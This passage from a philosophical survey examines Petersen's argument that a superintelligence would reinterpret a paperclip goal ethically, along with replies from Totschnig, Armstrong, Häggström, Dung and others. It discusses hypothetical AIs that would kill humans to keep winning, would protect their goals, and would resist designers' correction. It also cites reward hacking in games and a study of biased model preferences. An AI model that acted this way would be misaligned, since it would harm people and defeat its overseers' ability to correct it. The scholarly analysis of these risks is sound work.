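The emails have this effect only if the designers' wishes help determine which goal is the right one. If the machine's value criterion has nothing to do with the designers, the emails are equally likely whichever goal is right, so the credence stays at 0.5. The machine then chooses world A even though it knows exactly what the designers wanted. It seems that someone must first give the machine a criterion that refers to the designers' wishes, as the criterion in Bostrom's envelope example refers to what he wrote.

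Petersen could answer that the instruction already contains the criterion, because "paperclip" gets its meaning only from the people who use the word. But this would give the machine the human concept of a paperclip without necessarily giving it the human purpose. Someone can understand what a paperclip is and still collect paperclips for their shine. In 2020 Petersen left open where the content of a machine's goal comes from. His candidates included the designers' intentions, the paperclips themselves, and the images the machine receives from its camera.

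Humans give a further reason for doubt. People know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce, by making it rewarding to eat, have sex and care for their young. They do not conclude that reproduction is what they really want, and many use contraception to enjoy sex without reproducing. Petersen says that reproduction is not our one true final goal, and he warns that our actual goals might "totally subvert" the one nature "intended" for us. He adds that the designers of a superintelligence would have to do at least as well as natural selection.

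Designers have intentions and natural selection doesn't, but that difference doesn't make the designers' intentions the machine's own goals. Parents, for example, may have a child so that someone will take over the family farm. If their daughter learns this, she might give their wish some weight, especially if she loves them, but it doesn't mean that farming was her goal all along. Her affection gives her a reason to consider what they wanted, and a machine would need something that gave it a similar reason.

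### From a mad scientist to everyone

A machine that respected its designers' wishes would be only as good as the designers. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who seeks revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store, by building a machine to turn everything and everyone into paperclips. He argues that the machine would look beyond her intentions, because she too is a successor in other threads. While the machine is working out its goal, and perhaps its predecessors are still working out theirs, there is no fact about where one thread ends and another begins, only many goals that often conflict. The machine would handle these conflicts as it handles those among its own goals, by looking for coherence.

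It is unclear what makes something part of such a thread. The scientist's parents and teachers helped shape her, but they did not share her wish for revenge, so they are not part of the thread if its members must share a goal. If influence is enough, the thread also includes natural selection, whose "goal" people feel free to ignore. Petersen could say that her wish for revenge grew out of something most people want, such as respect, and that a coherent reasoner would see that an apology might serve her better. A good friend would reason this way, but the machine would do so only if it already cared about the deeper desire behind her wish for revenge.

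If the machine does take everyone's goals into account, Petersen thinks that making them cohere plausibly "just is ethical reasoning". He compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a friendly AI. The AI would act on the desires people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Bostrom had noted that this is close to some theories of what makes actions right, including one based on John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. Someone using that method starts with firm judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they make whichever revision leaves the whole more coherent. In 2020 Petersen suggested that a machine might start with an aversion to violence but conclude, from principles drawn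 from its other aversions, that some violence is justified.

These comparisons assume a starting point that the paperclip machine may not have. In Yudkowsky's proposal, designers would tell an AI to serve what people want, and Rawls's method begins with moral judgments. If Caligula brought his own judgments into reflective equilibrium, he would still torture people, only more consistently.

Even a machine that started from everyone's goals would have to decide how much weight to give each one. Counting every agent equally would be unworkable because software is easy to copy. If the machine made 80 billion copies of itself, the world's roughly eight billion humans would have only about 9% of the weight. If it instead counted each distinct goal once, a goal shared by a billion people would count no more than one person's unusual goal. It would also have to decide whether a sadist's wish to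 cause pain counts at all. Petersen could say that people's views about fairness are among the goals to make coherent, and most people would object to being outvoted by 80 billion copies. That would help, but people also disagree about fairness, and the machine would need weights to settle those disagreements too.

Some conflicts may have no satisfactory weighting. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. An illustration with invented numbers might start with a million people who have excellent lives, each at 100 on a scale of well-being.

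1. Raising them to 101 and adding a huge number of people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, does not make things worse.
2. If enough people join, having everyone at 2 is at least as good as that very unequal arrangement.
3. Having everyone at 3 is better than having everyone at 2.
4. The original million excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives at 3.

Each judgment is plausible, but they can't all be true. The first three imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the original million, which contradicts the fourth. No utility function can satisfy all four, whatever weights a machine chooses. A machine that learned its utility function from people would have the same problem.

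Eckersley recommends that an AI making high-stakes decisions treat some of these comparisons as uncertain. It must be unsure about at least two, because being sure of three would settle the fourth. When it faces an uncertain comparison, it could do nothing, look for a clearly better option or ask people to decide.

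## Simple goals, moral knowledge without motivation, and Petersen's later doubts

Petersen's argument applies only to a machine that is unsure what its goal requires, and he admitted that someone might build a superintelligence without that uncertainty. Its designers could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape, range of sizes and tolerances, and tell the machine to make as many as possible. An object would then count as a paperclip whether or not anyone was left to use it, so the machine would have no reason to ask why its designers wanted paperclips.

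Petersen offered several tentative reasons to doubt that such a simple goal could drive a superintelligence. One is that the content of a goal may depend partly on the ways an agent could pursue it. A superintelligence must have an enormous range of means, so its goal might be complex even if its description is short. Chess counts against this, because the rules define checkmate in a few lines even though AlphaZero has countless ways to win.

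He also suggested that a simple reward signal or utility function may not be enough to give a machine a mind. In 2020 Petersen answered this point himself, arguing that a system that behaves as if it valued paperclips above everything is just as dangerous if it has no genuine values.

A more technical reason is that there may be no sharp line between beliefs and desires. On the usual account, a machine scores an action a by its expected utility:

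EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w)

Here P(w | a) is the machine's belief about how likely the action is to lead to world w, and U(w) is how much it values that world. Together they form a very complicated function from actions to scores. Petersen thought the division of this complexity between beliefs and values might be largely arbitrary. If so, it may be a mistake to call any superintelligence's goal simple. But the machine would make the same choices however we divided the complexity. If it gives its highest score to killing everyone, it would still choose to do that if we described part of U as a belief.

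Petersen's remaining reason, the one other writers have taken up, is that a machine's picture of the world might change so much that even a simple goal would become complicated.

### Whether a goal can stay precise

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) called Petersen's exception "unnecessary" because technical terms get their meaning from other terms, and the whole network depends on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Since 1983, for example, scientists have defined the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. A paperclip's exact length therefore depends on a theory of light.

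Totschnig compares a machine whose theories have failed to a person today whose instructions mention phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. That person could read the instructions as their authors understood them and find that nobody can carry them out, or could ask what the authors would have meant if they had known modern chemistry.

The comparison proves less than Totschnig needs. The 1983 definition of the metre did not change the measured length of a paperclip by any amount that would matter in manufacturing. Better physics might lead the machine to describe the clip's alloy differently, but not to add a requirement that someone be able to use the clip. Even if the goal did break down, the machine would ask what its designers would have meant only if it already cared about their wishes.

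Totschnig and Petersen also expect different results from a machine that reinterprets its goal. Petersen expects it to move towards what people intended. Totschnig thinks nobody can predict which goal it will adopt, because humans have held many different worldviews and a superhuman machine's may be stranger than any of them. He concludes that people need not fear a paperclip maximizer but cannot hope to control a superintelligence. The first conclusion does not follow, because if nobody can predict the new goal, nobody can rule out one as bad as maximizing paperclips.

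In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) agrees that it is hard to imagine something both superintelligent and so rigid, but is not convinced that this makes it impossible. Dennis also questions the assumption that a machine would never change its own goal. No machine has a perfect model of the world, so it might take an action that unexpectedly alters its utility function. That is a good reason not to count on stable goals, though an accidental change is no more likely to make a machine kind than cruel.

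### Armstrong's case for arbitrary goals

Some years before Petersen's essay, Armstrong argued in *General Purpose Intelligence* that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. Like Bostrom, he made an exception for goals such as wanting to be stupid. He also excluded goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was.

One of his arguments uses an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make clips of one exact alloy. The AI lists its possible actions, asks the oracle how many clips each would produce, and takes the one that would produce the most. The combined system is a superintelligence with the same goal. Anyone who denies that it could exist has to explain why nobody could build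 an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

Armstrong also considers the idea that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals. They would have to do so even when their designers tried to prevent it. Designers with immoral goals would program their machine not to care about morality and would use every trick they knew to stop its goals from drifting.

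These arguments start from a goal that the machine can measure. In a footnote, Armstrong sets aside the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how a symbol inside a machine comes to stand for something in the world. This omission matters little when the goal is to make clips of an exact alloy, which a machine can weigh and test. It matters much more when the goal is "useful paperclips" or "happiness", because Petersen's argument is about how a machine would work out what such words require. Armstrong therefore makes Petersen's exception more credible but doesn't refute the main argument, which allows for the possibility of a bad superintelligence.

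Armstrong also does not claim that designers will choose a goal at random. Particular teams with particular aims will build the first advanced AIs, and he presents his conclusion to them mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. A cautious team might still choose a precise goal because it seemed easier to control. Petersen warned against this in 2020. He shared the worry that giving a powerful machine a deliberately vague goal is unwise, but he thought a precise one must be worse. Knowing a paperclip maximizer's exact goal would not make it less dangerous. Human values are complex and vague, so a goal simple enough to program directly would not match them.

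### Knowing what is right without caring

Some philosophers have suggested that a machine could become ethical more directly, by examining its goal, seeing that the goal is bad and giving it up. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this idea against the argument that superintelligence threatens human survival. They think the argument relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The claim that a machine will escape human control assumes general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis assumes instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one is given.

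An adult playing chess with a child can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and may let the child win. A chess program cannot reason about anything outside the game. But a machine would have to do so to become dangerous, for instance by realizing that it could win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program that works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They see no reason to think that such a program would never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

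Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied by going through four possibilities that Müller and Cannon had listed:

1. The machine is unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can.
2. It is able to reflect on them but does not. He thinks it would very probably reflect on its instrumental goals. Whether it would reflect on its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
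3. It reflects on its final goal but never revises it. He thinks this is nearly right.
4. It revises its goal but does not act on the new one. He rejects this because an AI's goal is, by definition, what it acts to achieve.

He defends the third answer by appeal to goal-content integrity. A paperclip maximizer that considered protecting ecosystems instead would still judge the change by its effect on the number of paperclips. Häggström describes one case in which it would switch. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it comes across unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees for the sake of the paperclips.

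The Go program can likewise consider the statement that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the statement is false, because the number of wins is one of the things held equal. If "bad" means "causes more suffering than pleasure", the program may accept the statement and still have no reason to care.

Häggström thinks the program might come to care if three disputed claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them will act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves a probability above zero. He also admits that his defence is slightly circular. He had argued that a machine which gave up paperclips for a worthier goal could never have had paperclips as its final goal, and this assumes that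 stable final goals are possible. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) had already examined several criticisms of the orthogonality thesis and found them "far from conclusive", though serious enough to call for caution in predicting what a superintelligence would want.

Dung focuses on the link between knowing what is right and doing it. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of the philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality accepted internalism or leaned towards it, and about 45% favoured the opposite view.

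Dung grants a strong version of internalism but argues that it still offers no protection. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist. They say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgments, and is perhaps only using moral words as other people use them. They would say the same of a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism therefore does not rule out such a superintelligence.

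Dung argues less decisively against the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to what matters morally may develop together. If they do, it might be hard to build a machine with only one of them. Dung answers that having an ability is different from wanting to use it, and points to systems trained by reinforcement learning. Some became extremely good at collecting points in a video game by going round in circles, because their designers had specified the score badly. But these systems have narrow skills, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train all of a superintelligence's abilities whatever reward they used. If they could not, Railton might be partly right.

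Petersen's argument avoids some of this dispute because his machine already aims to do what its instruction requires, and it studies other people's goals to find out what that is. It does not have to discover a moral truth and then find a motive to obey it. The gap between knowledge and motivation arises later, if the machine's value criterion does not refer to its designers' wishes.

Häggström compares these positions by picturing a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects, and asking where the goal could settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, every machine's goal settles in the same place. There could also be several stopping points, and designers would then need to start the machine near a good one. This last possibility fits coherence reasoning best, since a coherent Caligula has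 also reached a stopping point.

Few papers in this literature reply directly to Petersen. Totschnig discusses his essay and accepts its claim that paperclip goals are vague. Dennis discusses it mainly in response to Totschnig. Müller and Cannon do not cite Petersen, and neither does Häggström's 2021 paper. Dung cites only Petersen's 2020 paper, on why a machine would keep its goal. None of them examines the step Petersen called his own, from the machine's goal back to its designers' intentions.

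### Coherence in current models

One experiment on language models bears on whether coherent preferences tend to be good ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have coherent preferences by repeatedly asking each model which of two described outcomes it preferred and looking for a utility function that fit its answers. Larger models gave more coherent answers. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, the chance of finding a cycle fell below 1%.

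The preferences did not become reliably ethical. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This fits the view that preferences can be coherent and still bad. But the models were choosing between short descriptions, and their answers may not predict what they would do. They were also not trying to work out an uncertain goal, as Petersen's machine would be.

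### Petersen's change of mind

Petersen lost confidence in his own reassurance fairly quickly. In 2020 he wrote that he had gone into the literature on superintelligence sceptical and "came out scared". He described the earlier essay as the best comfort he could find in reply to Bostrom, but "pretty cold" comfort. He told readers who wanted to dismiss the danger that Bostrom had very probably dealt with their reasons already. In his *New York Post* article of April 2023, he wrote that his own objections were among those Bostrom had already refuted. He also signed the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The 30% estimate is therefore his view as of 2016.

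His 2020 proposal requires much more from the designers than the earlier essay did. The machine's ethics depend on the simple values they choose, because the proposal does not rely on teleological threads to connect the machine with everyone else's goals.

Petersen also considered what it would take for a machine to want anything. An ordinary paperclip-making machine does not want to make paperclips, because it simply stops when the wire runs out. He imagined one that looked for more wire, protected its power supply, experimented with new designs and eventually persuaded people to bring it materials. He thought that people who define wanting by what a system does should then accept that the machine literally wants to make paperclips.

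In a 2025 talk, Petersen defended a view he calls "desire homuncularism". A homunculus is an imaginary little person inside the head, and some philosophers explain a mind as a team of homunculi, each much simpler than the whole. Petersen applies this idea to desire, arguing that real caring is built up from simpler parts that care in simpler ways. He continued the subject in 2026 with talks about agents that "give a damn".

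The idea resembles the miktotelic machine, whose complex goal comes from many simple ones, but it shows a danger in that design. Petersen holds that a system that really cares is more likely to fight for its goals. That would be welcome if the designers had found the right mixture of simple values, but if they had made a mistake, the machine would resist their attempts to correct it.
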